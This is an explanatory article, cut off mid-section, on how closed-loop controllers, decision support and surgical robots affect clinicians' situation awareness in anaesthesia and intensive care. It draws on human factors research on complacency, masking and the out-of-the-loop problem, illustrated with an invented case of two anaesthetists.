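# Keeping clinicians aware of the patient when AI supports surgery and intensive care

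## What is a clinician's mental model of the patient, and which tasks have machines taken over?

Anaesthetists and intensive care staff look after patients who are often unconscious and whose blood pressure, breathing and oxygen supply can change within minutes. They follow those changes on monitors and treat them through pumps and ventilators, some of which now adjust the treatment themselves. *Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Closed Loop Devices* (Wingert, Lee and Cannesson, 2021) traces this automation to the 1950s, when Bickford and others built a device that dosed anaesthetic gas according to the patient's electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Newer software predicts problems or recommends a treatment, and in many operations surgeons now work through a robot or with a navigation system. Each of these machines does some of the work from which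 clinicians used to learn how the patient was doing. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, examine how this change affects clinicians' understanding of the patient and whether they still have that understanding when the machine fails.

In a hypothetical case, two anaesthetists in separate operating theatres are each looking after a patient during a long abdominal operation. Both patients are bleeding, but each has a normal mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) of 72 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). In both theatres, a pump delivers noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, and a controller adjusts the dose. The first anaesthetist has noticed that the pump is running three times as fast as it was half an hour ago and that the suction bottle is filling. She concludes that her patient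 is bleeding and that the drug is holding the pressure up, so she sends for blood. The second anaesthetist has looked only at the pressure and does not realise that his patient is bleeding.

Both clinicians are right that the pressure is normal, but only the first knows why, so only she can predict what will happen if the pump stops.

### The mental model and the three levels of awareness

The first anaesthetist has a mental model of the patient, a working understanding of what is wrong with the patient, what is keeping the patient stable and how the patient will respond to treatment. Building one takes effort. *Avatar-based versus conventional vital sign display in a central monitor* describes how anaesthesia staff must continuously watch the patient and the surroundings and combine alarms, waveforms and numbers into a picture of the present and the immediate future.

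Some parts of that picture, such as a diseased heart valve, change slowly, while others change by the minute. The part that needs constant updating is usually called situation awareness. The term comes from aviation, and nearly everyone uses the definition by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, who divided awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next.

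*Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care* translates the levels into clinical terms. At level 1 the clinician takes in information from the patient's appearance and speech, the monitors, the charts, the ventilator, the surgical field and the rest of the team. In the invented case this means noticing the pressure, the pump rate and the contents of the suction bottle. At level 2 the clinician works out the patient's state. A normal pressure, a rising drug dose and a filling suction bottle together mean blood loss, though none of them does alone. At level 3 the clinician estimates how the patient's state will change over the next minutes and hours. The first anaesthetist expects the pressure to fall once the drug can no longer make up for the missing blood, so she orders blood while the pressure is still normal.

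Inattention is only one possible explanation for the second anaesthetist's error. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care* reproduces Endsley's list of errors, which helps to separate the possibilities. He may never have looked at the pump, which is a level 1 error, a failure to observe data. He may have seen the higher rate but made nothing of it, because he lacked an adequate mental model or relied too heavily on a default assumption, both of which are level 2 errors. Or he may have understood that the patient was losing blood but assumed that the present steady state would continue, which is a level 3 error that Endsley calls over-projection of current trends. A louder alarm on the pump might prevent the level 1 error but would do little to prevent the others.

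The mental model also affects what a clinician pays attention to. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival to Endsley's account called the perceptual cycle, in which expectations guide where a person looks and what the person finds then revises those expectations. If this is right, errors in the model tend to persist, because an anaesthetist who does not suspect bleeding has little reason to glance at the suction bottle. The two accounts are compatible as long as Endsley's levels are not read as a fixed sequence of steps.

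One critic quoted by Moens and colleagues calls situation awareness "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Others object to locating it in one person's head. They argue that awareness belongs to the whole system of people, tools and displays, and that what matters is whether the right information reaches the right place. This objection has some force in an operating theatre, where the surgeon may know about the bleeding before the anaesthetist does. However, it does not solve the problem in the invented case. The pump rate was on a display in the second theatre all along, so in a sense the system had the information, but nobody in the room was in a position to use it.

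### How researchers measure awareness

Researchers cannot observe a clinician's understanding directly, and performance is a poor substitute for it. The second anaesthetist's patient, for example, has perfect blood pressure. Researchers therefore ask clinicians questions, in two main ways.

The first is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter runs a simulated case, stops it at a moment the participant cannot predict, removes the displays and asks about the situation. The experimenter then compares the answers with those of experts who know everything about the simulated patient. Writing the questions is laborious because someone must first analyse the task to establish what a clinician needs to know at each point to reach each goal. For the invented case, a minimal set might have one question for each level of situation awareness: What is the noradrenaline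 rate now? Why has it risen? What will the pressure do if the infusion stops? The second anaesthetist could get all three wrong even though the patient looks healthy.

In *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?*, researchers who trained intensive care teams stopped one simulated case after about five minutes and handed out 13 questions. In another case, they spread 26 questions over two stops.

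The second technique, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the task running and the displays in view. Francis Durso and his colleagues developed it. *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999) describes a study that used both SPAM and SAGAT with twelve air traffic control instructors handling simulated traffic. In the SPAM condition, a telephone rang at the controller's desk. When the controller picked up, an experimenter read out a question with two possible answers, such as which of two named aircraft was lower, and timed the reply. In the SAGAT condition, a laptop beeped, the simulation froze, and the controller turned away from the radar screen to answer on the keyboard.

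SAGAT and SPAM use different procedures because they rest on different ideas of what awareness is. SAGAT counts correct answers from memory. SPAM mainly measures how quickly operators answer, on the reasoning that competent operators need not remember every fact if they know where to find it. A controller can read an aircraft's call sign off the screen, and an anaesthetist can read the pump rate off the pump, so it would be odd to mark her down for not memorising it. But a question about the pump may prompt an anaesthetist who has lost track of it to look, which would close the gap the experimenter wanted to detect.

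Durso and colleagues asked half of their questions about the present and half about the future. Controllers who did better on the future questions left fewer control actions outstanding at the end of the session, while those who did better on the present questions left more. With twelve participants and a lenient statistical threshold, this result is only suggestive. But it agrees with Durso's earlier finding in chess that understanding the current position separated novices from good players, while only questions about the future of the game separated masters from the intermediate group. Anticipating what will happen next (Level 3) seems to be a distinct ability, and it is plausibly the one that matters most to a clinician who may have to take control at short notice.

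Moens and colleagues, who reviewed 14 systematic reviews of awareness measures, prefer SAGAT to SPAM. SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness 85.5% of the time across 152 studies, and 94% of the time in the 64 studies that followed the intended procedure. SPAM did so 64% of the time. These percentages show how often a technique found a difference that theory had predicted, so if the theory was wrong and no difference existed, a correct reading counts as a miss. SPAM also lets participants put off answering until they are less busy, and in 6 of 15 studies its questions worsened performance or added to workload. None of the 11 studies that looked for such an effect with SAGAT found one, although some of the reviews judge its freezes intrusive.

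The larger limitation is that nobody can pause a real operation to test clinicians' awareness, so studies that use SAGAT in its proper form take place in simulators.

Two easier methods also appear in the clinical literature, and each can mislead. The first is asking people to rate their own awareness. These ratings mostly don't agree with SAGAT or SPAM, and Moens and colleagues report the explanation that they reflect confidence and workload instead. The second anaesthetist would presumably rate his own awareness highly. The other method is eye-tracking, which shows where a clinician looks. For example, in *Towards Modeling Situational Awareness Through Visual Attention in Clinical Simulations*, Gao, Das and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 40 participants, from junior doctors to experienced clinicians, in a virtual cardiac arrest. Gaze is evidence about perception, but it doesn't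 show whether the person understood what they saw.

### How a closed-loop controller works

The controller in the invented case is a closed-loop controller, a device that measures a variable and adjusts a treatment by itself to hold that variable at a target. A household thermostat works the same way. Wingert and colleagues name three components: a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The example below uses made-up numbers to show what each does during one cycle.

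The *sensor* comes first. A catheter in the patient's artery gives a mean pressure of 68 mmHg. Next comes the *target*, which the anaesthetist has set at 72. The controller subtracts one from the other and finds a shortfall of 4. It then applies a *rule* that turns the shortfall into a change of dose. A very simple rule would be:

new pump rate = old pump rate + 0.1 × (target − measured pressure)

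When the pressure is 4 mmHg below target, the rule raises the rate by 0.4 millilitres per hour. The *pump*, which is the actuator, delivers the drug at the new rate, the patient's vessels narrow, and the pressure changes. The sensor then measures the pressure again, which closes the loop.

Now suppose that the patient is slowly bleeding, and that the pressure keeps falling to 68 mmHg before each correction. Twenty corrections raise the pump rate from 4 to 12 millilitres per hour, while the pressure stays within 4 mmHg of its target. The rule has worked as its designers intended, but it contains no term for the cause of the shortfall. Bleeding and overly deep anaesthesia can both produce the same 4 mmHg shortfall, and the formula makes the same correction for both, so only the anaesthetist's mental model can account for the cause.

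The last element is a set of *limits*. A designer will normally cap the pump rate and the size of any single change, and will specify whether the device sounds an alarm, holds the last dose, or hands control to the clinician when the sensor signal is missing or implausible. If the cap in this example is 15 millilitres per hour, the controller at 12 can raise the rate by only 3 more, and once it reaches 15 it can do nothing further about a falling pressure.

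Limits matter because a measured value can change for reasons the rule does not cover. Seger and Cannesson (2020), in *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia*, give the example of a ventilator that adjusts a patient's breathing to hold exhaled carbon dioxide at a target. Under ordinary conditions the physiology is well understood and the programming is easy. But a clot in the lung, a heart attack, a displaced breathing tube or a disconnected hose will also alter the carbon dioxide reading, and none of these calls for a change in ventilation. A clot in the lung typically lowers the reading, so a controller that followed its rule would ventilate the patient less, which would not treat the clot.

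Rules can be much more elaborate than the one above. The examples Wingert and colleagues give range from a simple rule that gives a dose of fluid whenever a measurement crosses a threshold to rules that use machine learning. They write that most closed-loop systems in practice use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves by trial and feedback. They cite no source for this, and it is doubtful given how much a fixed formula can do. A clinician can anticipate a fixed rule after a little experience with it, but may not be able to anticipate a learned one.

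Target-controlled infusion is a common open-loop system that can be mistaken for a closed-loop one. The anaesthetist chooses a drug concentration, and the pump calculates the dose from a mathematical model of how the drug spreads through an average body. The system has a target and a dosing rule, as a closed-loop controller does, but the rule uses no feedback from the patient, so the anaesthetist has to notice when a patient differs from the average.

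### Four stages of automation

Closing the loop is only one way of giving work to a machine. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a now-standard scheme that divides any task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The level of automation is how much of the work the machine does at each stage, and a single system can have a high level at one stage and none at the next.

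The scheme shows which part of the clinician's work a given machine replaces, and therefore which source of the mental model it replaces.

| System | Gathering information | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic anaesthetic record | Machine | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician |
| Warning of low blood pressure or sepsis | Machine | Machine | Clinician | Clinician |
| Treatment recommendation | Machine | Machine | Machine proposes, clinician chooses | Clinician |
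| Closed-loop anaesthesia | Machine | Machine | Machine, within the clinician's target | Machine |
| Closed-loop ventilation | Machine | Machine | Machine, within the clinician's target | Machine |
| Surgical navigation | Machine | Machine locates the instrument, surgeon interprets | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| Surgeon-controlled robot | Camera supplies the view | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot reproduces the surgeon's movements |

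The table's entries are simplified. They show what the work no longer requires of the clinician, but an anaesthetist with a closed-loop controller can still gather information by looking at the patient. With an automatic record, the anaesthetist doesn't have to write down the pressure every few minutes, and so doesn't have to look at it for that purpose. With a closed-loop controller, routine dosing doesn't require anyone to look at all. People who supervise automation in this way become worse at noticing when it fails and at taking over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

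Unlike the other machines, the surgeon-controlled robot acts but makes no decisions. Seger and Cannesson reserve the word "automation" for a machine that can alter its own function, without direct input, to pursue an objective the user has set. By this definition, a thermostat counts as automation, while the robot is only a sophisticated instrument.

### What is in use in 2026, and what is still in trials

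It is hard to say exactly how widely hospitals use several of these systems. Published reviews tend to document whether a system has regulatory approval and is on the market, but not whether staff use it every day. Approval, availability and use also vary a good deal between countries.

Record-keeping is the clearest example of a task that machines routinely do. Where hospitals have installed an anaesthesia information system, it records readings from the monitors and the anaesthesia machine as they arrive. Seger and Cannesson point out that the record used to serve only for later reference. Once it became a live store of data, other software could use it, which is how most decision support came about.

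Decision support is software that predicts, warns or recommends and leaves the action to the clinician. Seger and Cannesson described it as common in operating theatres as early as 2020. It ranges from simple reminders based on guidelines to predictions that a patient's blood pressure will fall in the coming minutes. The best-known predictive product is the Hypotension Prediction Index, which computes a risk score for hypotension (low blood pressure) from the patient's own signals. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a long overview of the field, includes it among current applications but doesn't establish how many anaesthetists use it. Other software uses the patient's record to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and staff decide what the alert means. Sepsis warnings and programs that recommend a specific treatment are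 probably in use at some hospitals but not others.

Closed-loop anaesthesia is most advanced in Japan. Companies there began promoting automated anaesthesia systems in 2023, and the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists has published guidelines with standards for hospitals and doctors, according to Ito, Mitarai and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection*. Closed-loop systems usually measure depth of anaesthesia with the bispectral index, a score that a monitor calculates from the EEG. They use it to adjust the infusion of propofol, which keeps the patient unconscious, and often of remifentanil, a painkiller.

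However, Ito and colleagues at Kyoto University explain that the controller manages only the middle of the operation, and the anaesthetist still switches modes by hand at the beginning and end. The patient needs more painkiller before the first incision, and the drug takes time to work, so someone has to act before any vital sign changes. A controller that measures only vital signs cannot detect this need. The group proposes using a ceiling camera and software to detect when staff lay the blue sterile drapes over the patient, which happened a median of about eight minutes before the incision in their 110 recorded operations. This is still research, so for now the anaesthetist has to project what the patient will need, while the controller corrects changes in vital signs after they occur.

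Elsewhere, automation is patchier and the published record is older. In May 2020, Seger and Cannesson wrote that no fully automatic anaesthesia system was approved for commercial use in the United States, though closed-loop dosing of anaesthetic gas was already on sale in some other markets. They expected automation to become the norm in the operating room within ten years. A year later, Wingert and colleagues (Cannesson is an author of both papers) acknowledged that most anaesthetists did not yet use closed-loop systems in daily practice. They attributed this to regulation, worries about safety and liability, and the lack of convincing evidence that patients do better. About four years of the forecast period remain, and manual switching in the country that has gone furthest with automation does not suggest that the forecast will be met early.

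Controllers for blood pressure and fluids are further from routine use. The device in the invented case is of this kind. Researchers have tried closed-loop phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, in women having a caesarean section under spinal anaesthesia, and closed-loop noradrenaline in a first group of 20 surgical patients. Others have tested controllers that give fluid when the heart's measured output suggests the patient needs it. Seger and Cannesson also describe feasibility studies that run separate loops for unconsciousness, pain relief and fluids in the same patient. All of this was trial work at the time of those reviews.

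It is harder to say how far machines have taken over ventilation, partly because the name "closed-loop ventilation" covers different machines. In about half of the nine trials that Wingert and colleagues found, the controller measured the oxygen in the patient's blood through a finger clip and adjusted the oxygen in the gas. In the others, it used the size and rate of the breaths and the exhaled carbon dioxide to adjust how strongly the ventilator supported each breath. Clinicians disagree about which of these measurements should guide ventilation, whereas a blood sugar controller has one agreed measurement and one drug. The nine trials show that the technique has moved well beyond the laboratory, but not how many intensive care units let the ventilator adjust itself overnight.

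Surgeons have used robots that follow their hand movements for about two decades. With the da Vinci, the surgeon sits at a console away from the operating table and sees the patient through a camera. Computer planning is also established in some brain and bone surgery, and navigation systems show the surgeon where an instrument is in relation to the patient's scans. Software that interprets the operation as it happens is much less mature. According to *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, such software has had limited effect on surgery so far because developers train their models on too few operations, often only dozens. One available product annotates the video of an operation and emails it to the surgeon five minutes after the case ends, too late to affect anyone's awareness of the patient during surgery. The paper's examples of research models include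 programs that mark safe and dangerous zones for cutting and programs that steer a colonoscope. Its two examples of autonomous robots are a system that joins sections of intestine in pigs and another that removes gallbladders from pig tissue on a bench.

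## How does a clinician's picture of the patient go out of date while a machine is working?

The second anaesthetist in the earlier example may have understood his patient well when the operation began. He had read the notes, given the anaesthetic and chosen the controller's target. Half an hour later the patient was bleeding, but the anaesthetist's mental model did not include the bleeding. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this. Some rest on laboratory experiments, most of which used simulated aircraft instead of patients. Others rest on aviation incident reports, and some are closer to plausible arguments.

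### Watching teaches less than doing

An anaesthetist who adjusts a noradrenaline pump by hand tests her understanding of the patient with each change. Suppose she increases the dose and expects blood pressure to rise by about 5 mmHg. If it rises by only 2, something about the patient has probably changed, and she has learned this without looking for it. A colleague whose controller makes the same increase can read the same numbers, but he made no prediction, so the weak response doesn't surprise him.

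In their review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) point out that direct control requires a person to plan, choose responses and carry out a strategy, while monitoring requires only scanning the displays and comparing them with what is familiar. They cite Wickens and Kessel, who found that operators removed from the control of a system reacted more slowly and less accurately. They also cite Endsley and Rodgers, whose air traffic controllers were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft when they passively watched recorded traffic. Endsley and Kiris linked the same shift from active to passive work to slow recovery after automation fails.

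Keeping even one step of the task may help clinicians stay aware of the patient. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compares manual control with two levels of automation in a military flying task. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot still decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring part of the task under partial automation than under full automation. Making the final decision may have kept them involved, or they may have benefited from following the target more closely in order to decide. The result concerns only reaction time, and a pilot can react quickly to a signal without understanding what caused it.

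### Attention declines over a long watch

Vigilance is the ability to keep attending to rare and unpredictable signals. According to Weltner (1991), in *"Human Factors" Improve Safety; Anesthesia Applications Sought*, its formal study began with early radar operators, who struggled with a monotonous but critical task. In the experiments that Gouraud and colleagues review, people got worse at picking out such signals the longer they watched, and several studies suggest that nobody can attend efficiently for hours.

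Mosier and colleagues found a similar pattern in reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. They judged that 77% of the incidents with suspected over-reliance on automation involved a probable failure of vigilance. However, both the over-reliance and the failure of vigilance were judged afterwards from written reports, and a reader who already knows that a pilot missed something will easily conclude that the pilot wasn't paying attention.

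The results were more mixed in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance during a supervisory task* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), in which twelve volunteers watched a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes. An autopilot occasionally changed the altitude, speed, heading or flaps, and the volunteers had to say whether each change went in the same direction as the one before. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, which the researchers take as a sign of falling alertness, but their answers became neither slower nor less accurate.

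But the autopilot made 154 changes, about one every 35 seconds, and the volunteers had a break halfway through. An anaesthetist whose controller is holding the pressure on target may go much longer with nothing to respond to.

### People check a reliable machine less

Automation complacency means checking a machine less than its reliability warrants. Checking somewhat less is sensible, since an anaesthetist who verified every reading by hand would have no time for anything else. But experience is a poor guide to how much checking is enough.

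Suppose a controller fails dangerously in one operation out of 1,000 (an invented figure). An anaesthetist who uses it 500 times has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of never seeing such a failure. If the controller failed in only one operation out of 10,000, the chance would be about 95%. A record of 500 operations without a dangerous failure is therefore quite likely with either controller, and is weak evidence of which one she has.

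Parasuraman and colleagues produced the first experimental evidence of complacency, in a study described by Gouraud and colleagues. Non-pilots worked on a flight simulation with three tasks: keeping a marker on target, managing fuel and watching the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Without automation, they detected over 70% of the malfunctions. When automation watched the systems and they did the other two tasks by hand, they detected far fewer of the malfunctions that it missed. Detection did not suffer when supervising the automation was their only task.

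In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) drew the same lesson from a wider set of studies, concluding that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. On this account, complacent operators are rationing their attention, giving less of it to whatever seems to be working without them. An Eastern Airlines crew did this with fatal results when they concentrated on a warning light and failed to notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

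If the account carries over to anaesthesia, anaesthetists will check a controller least when they are busy with something else, such as a difficult airway or a second drip. The patient is often least stable at those times.

Parasuraman and Manzey also discuss automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately. This means following a machine's advice, or taking its silence as reassurance, instead of making one's own assessment. A clinician might give fluid because the software recommends it, without asking whether this patient's heart can cope with more, or assume the patient isn't bleeding because no alarm has sounded.

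Parasuraman and Manzey explain both problems in terms of attention, but a clinician can show one without the other. The second anaesthetist could have avoided complacency by checking the pressure every minute and still have accepted "on target" instead of judging for himself how the patient was doing.

### Thoughts drift from the task

The attention that automation frees can go to thoughts unrelated to the task at hand, which psychologists call mind wandering. In the studies that Gouraud and colleagues collect, people spend between 24% and 60% of their time on such thoughts. Monotonous, easy and familiar tasks produce more of them.

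Casner and Schooler tested this by having pilots fly simulated airport approaches at different levels of automation and interrupting them at set times to ask what they were thinking about. Pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they were not interacting with the system. They could have used the spare time for Endsley's level 3 awareness by planning the rest of the flight, but they tended to think about unrelated matters.

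Gouraud and colleagues suggest that mind wandering is linked to complacency, because a person who trusts the machine puts less effort into monitoring it and thinks about other things instead. They acknowledge that the link could run the other way, with mind wandering making the person readier to trust the machine. Their later experiment complicates the first explanation, because it found that mind wandering was independent of how reliable the automation was. If trust caused mind wandering, a more reliable machine ought to produce more of it.

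Gouraud and colleagues also describe a model by Smallwood and colleagues in which inattention reinforces itself. A person who is thinking about something else takes in less, so their mental model of the situation becomes poorer. Events then seem less meaningful and hold the person's attention less well, so the perceptual cycle degrades the mental model further instead of improving it. This would explain how an anaesthetist could look at the pump several times during a bleed without grasping what it meant, but the evidence that Gouraud and colleagues cite on poor comprehension comes mainly from people reading texts.

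Ficarella and colleagues tested more directly how having little to do affects people. They varied the wait between the autopilot's changes from 8 to 92 seconds and expected people to disengage during the longer waits. After longer waits, the volunteers responded more slowly, moved their eyes less and looked at each place for longer. This pattern differed from the blinking that came with time on task, which suggests that disengagement and falling alertness are separate problems and that an operator may have one without the other.

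The slowing was small, however. If the paper gives response times in seconds, as the size of its estimates suggests, response times after the shortest and longest waits differed by about a quarter of a second, which would hardly matter in an operation where a bleed develops over minutes. Accuracy did not change with the wait, but the researchers left out the trials in which a volunteer gave no answer, about 10% by their account. The accuracy result therefore excludes the trials most like a clinician missing a patient's decline. The researchers also did not ask the volunteers what they were thinking about, so mind wandering is only one possible reason for the slower responses.

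### Automation removes cues

An anaesthetist who turns up a pump by hand knows she has done it, and if she does it for the third time in ten minutes, she is likely to wonder why. Other people in the theatre may also notice her reaching for the pump. A controller that changes the dose by itself removes these cues for everyone, even if the new dose appears on a screen.

The best evidence that people can miss changes they didn't command comes from cockpits. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes studies by Nadine Sarter and David Woods of pilots using flight management computers. These computers have several modes, each controlling the aircraft differently, and sometimes switch modes without a command from the pilot. Pilots missed such changes, particularly during busy descents and approaches.

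Before a plane crash at Bangalore, the pilot apparently selected a lower altitude without realising that, at that moment, doing so would also switch the automation into a descent mode with the engines at idle. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact.

Woods and colleagues also report a series of incidents in heart surgery with a device that controlled the flow of drugs for blood pressure and heart rate. The device counted falling drops, compared the count with the set rate, and adjusted the flow. This closed loop controlled only the drip rate and did not measure the patient. In each incident, incorrect assembly or a malfunction caused the device to deliver a drug while the physicians believed it was off. The physicians saw the patient's condition change, but nothing on the device showed that the drug was flowing, so they did not identify the device as the cause. They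 treated the changes with other therapies, and no patient was harmed.

These incidents are valuable because they involved real patients and experienced staff. But their lesson for automation is limited, because the physicians lost track of what a machine was doing but could still see that something was happening to the patient.

### Masking

A controller can also hide a patient's decline by compensating for it, which is called masking. The second anaesthetist's patient is an example, and some invented figures show how the timing works.

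Suppose that a patient loses 30 millilitres of blood a minute. A controller holds the blood pressure on target with a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The dose starts at 0.05 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min), and the controller must add 0.01 each minute to make up for the bleeding. The designer has set a maximum dose of 0.25. After *t* minutes:

blood lost = 30 × *t*

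dose needed = 0.05 + 0.01 × *t*

The controller reaches its maximum when 0.05 + 0.01 × *t* = 0.25, which gives *t* = 20 minutes.

| Time (minutes) | Blood lost (mL) | Vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min) | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | On target |
| 5 | 150 | 0.10 | On target |
| 10 | 300 | 0.15 | On target |
| 15 | 450 | 0.20 | On target |
| 20 | 600 | 0.25 (maximum) | On target |
| 21 | 630 | 0.25 (0.26 needed) | Falling |

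For 20 minutes, the patient's blood pressure is the same as it would be without the bleeding. An anaesthetist who watches only the pressure gets the first sign of trouble after the patient has lost 600 millilitres of blood, when the controller can give no more drug. But the dose starts to rise in the first minute. An alert set to sound when the dose doubled would go off at 5 minutes, after a loss of 150 millilitres and 15 minutes before the pressure began to fall.

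The drug would keep the blood pressure up just as well if the anaesthetist gave it by hand. But if she raised the dose in steps of 0.04, she would have to turn up the pump five times in those 20 minutes, and she would probably start looking for a reason well before the fifth. The controller causes harm by raising the dose for her, because she then isn't prompted to look for a reason by having to do it herself.

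Unlike complacency and mind wandering, which are failures to look, masking can mislead even an attentive clinician. An anaesthetist could watch a masked blood pressure for the whole 20 minutes without learning anything about the bleeding. To detect it, she has to look at something else, such as the dose, the suction bottle or the patient's heart rate.

The straight-line model leaves out a good deal of physiology:

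- **The body compensates too.** A bleeding patient's own blood vessels narrow and the heart speeds up. An average adult has about 5 litres of blood, so 600 millilitres is roughly 12% of it, and a healthy person can often lose that much with little change in pressure. Anaesthesia weakens these defences but does not abolish them. The dose might therefore rise slowly at first and steeply later, and the alert would then sound after more than 5 minutes.
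- **The drug may stop working before the controller reaches its maximum.** Narrowing the vessels does less and less for the pressure as the heart has less blood to pump. A real patient's pressure might fall at 15 minutes, or at 12.
- **Pressure is not blood flow.** A vasopressor can keep the pressure normal while the kidneys and gut receive less blood than they need, so the patient may be worse off at 20 minutes than the loss of 600 millilitres suggests.
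- **Other things raise the dose.** Because overly deep anaesthesia does so too, an alert on a doubled dose would sometimes sound for patients who were not bleeding, and staff might learn to ignore it.

The model also assumes that nobody gives fluid or mentions the blood. In a real theatre, the surgeon may well mention the blood in the first few minutes.

The same reasoning applies to ventilators that adjust their own oxygen supply. If part of a lung collapses, such a ventilator can keep the patient's blood oxygen reading at 96% by raising the oxygen in the gas from, say, 30% to 60%. A nurse who looks only at the blood reading sees no change, even though the patient now needs twice the oxygen concentration to maintain it.

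Both examples follow from how the controllers work, so masking can happen, but we can't tell from them how often it does or how often a clinician notices the rising dose in time. To find out, researchers would need records from closed-loop treatment that show when the dose began to rise and when someone first responded.

### A new monitoring system in cardiac anaesthesia

A machine can interfere with a clinician's picture of the patient even if it doesn't control anything. In *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, Cook and Woods (1996) studied a new computerised monitoring system in cardiac anaesthesia, following physicians' use of it through 22 heart and chest operations. In most of these operations, a heart-lung machine temporarily took over the patient's circulation. The researchers used process tracing, which means reconstructing a person's reasoning from a detailed record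 of what the person did.

The new system put on one screen the measurements that separate devices had each displayed in a fixed place. Woods and colleagues, drawing on earlier reports of what appears to be the same fieldwork, explain why this caused trouble. The measurements now appeared in windows that physicians could open, move and arrange through menus. The designers meant this flexibility as a benefit, but physicians now had to call up related measurements one after another, remember where to find them, and clear away windows that might be covering something important.

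These jobs took attention away from the patient, especially when the patient was unstable, because the anaesthetist then needed more information faster and had to do more work with the menus to get it. Cook and Woods found that the new burdens tended to fall at times of high demand. The aviation researcher Earl Wiener had already named this pattern "clumsy automation", in which the machine helps when there is little to do and adds work when there is a lot.

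The physicians coped in two ways. Cook and Woods call the first *system tailoring*, which means changing the device to suit the work. The physicians settled on a fixed screen layout, so that each measurement was always in the same place, and gave up most of the flexibility the designers had provided. The second was *task tailoring*, which means changing the work to suit the device. They dealt with the screen during quiet periods so they would not have to touch it in a crisis, and they kept to a few familiar routes through the menus to avoid getting lost.

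With the fixed layout, the physicians had rebuilt something like the old row of separate devices. This suggests that they had relied on taking in the patient's state at a glance, without first deciding what to ask for. It also suggests that clinicians will put considerable effort into protecting their picture of the patient when a machine makes it harder to maintain. Woods and colleagues add that because clinicians work around a badly designed machine, it appears to run smoothly, and its designers may never learn that anything is wrong. The workarounds can also fail in an unusual case, when the anaesthetist needs a screen that she has never used.

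The study shows skilled people at work on real patients, which few of the experiments on complacency or mind wandering do. But observing 22 operations cannot show how often a physician lost track of a patient because of the screen, and monitors have changed a great deal since. The study is better evidence about when a machine requires attention than about what clinicians miss as a result.

### Can automation free attention for the patient?

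A controller can also help an anaesthetist stay aware of the patient. Adjusting a pump every few minutes takes time away from watching the surgical field, examining the patient and planning the next hour. A controller can take over the adjustments and free her to do those things. In the invented case, both anaesthetists had a controller, and the first one noticed the bleeding.

Some of the experimental evidence supports this argument. Parasuraman's participants supervised the automation well enough when they had nothing else to do. In the weapon-release experiment, pilots had more tracking error under manual control than with either level of automation, so automating part of the work improved their performance on the rest.

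The argument holds in an operating theatre only if the machine saves attention overall, counting the time staff spend setting it up, checking it and dealing with its alarms, and saves it when clinicians have little to spare. The monitoring system that Cook and Woods studied took up more of their attention at those times. A controller that ran untouched through the middle of an operation and needed staff to intervene only during a crisis would have the same fault.

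The clinician must then give the saved attention to the patient. The pilots in Casner and Schooler's study did not give theirs to the flight. In cardiac anaesthesia, *The effect of electronic record keeping and transesophageal echocardiography* (1997) reports that automatic records modestly reduced the time spent on record keeping during one phase of the operation but had no effect on vigilance. Managers also influence where the attention goes. If a hospital buys controllers so that one anaesthetist can look after two theatres, much of the saved attention goes to the other patient.

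Finally, the clinician has to look in the right place, since spare time spent watching a masked blood pressure gives no warning. Knowing where to look requires some idea of what might be going wrong, and an anaesthetist who has left the adjustments to the controller for an hour has had fewer chances to form one.

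## Why is it slow to take back control after automation fails?

Suppose the noradrenaline pump in the second theatre stops. Noradrenaline wears off within minutes, so the pressure the controller has been holding at 72 mmHg soon begins to fall. The anaesthetist is standing beside the pump and knows how to work it, but he still has to discover that it has stopped, that it had been running at three times its earlier rate, and that his patient has lost a lot of blood. If he restarts it at the rate he remembers, the pressure will probably keep falling and he won't know why. If the first anaesthetist's pump stopped at the same moment, she would only have to notice that it had stopped.

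The second anaesthetist has the out-of-the-loop problem. In slides for a 2000 talk, Endsley divided it into difficulty detecting that the system has failed and difficulty working out what state it is in. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) also includes the loss of manual skill. Skill loss takes much longer to develop than a gap in awareness, which can open within half an hour.

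### Six steps and a deadline

Recovery time runs from the failure of the automation until the clinician has the patient under effective control again. It has six parts:

1. noticing that something has failed
2. finding out what the machine was doing
3. rebuilding the mental model of the patient
4. choosing an action
5. carrying it out
6. waiting for the treatment to work

The patient is safe only if these times add up to less than the time available:

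noticing + finding out + rebuilding + choosing + acting + waiting < time before harm

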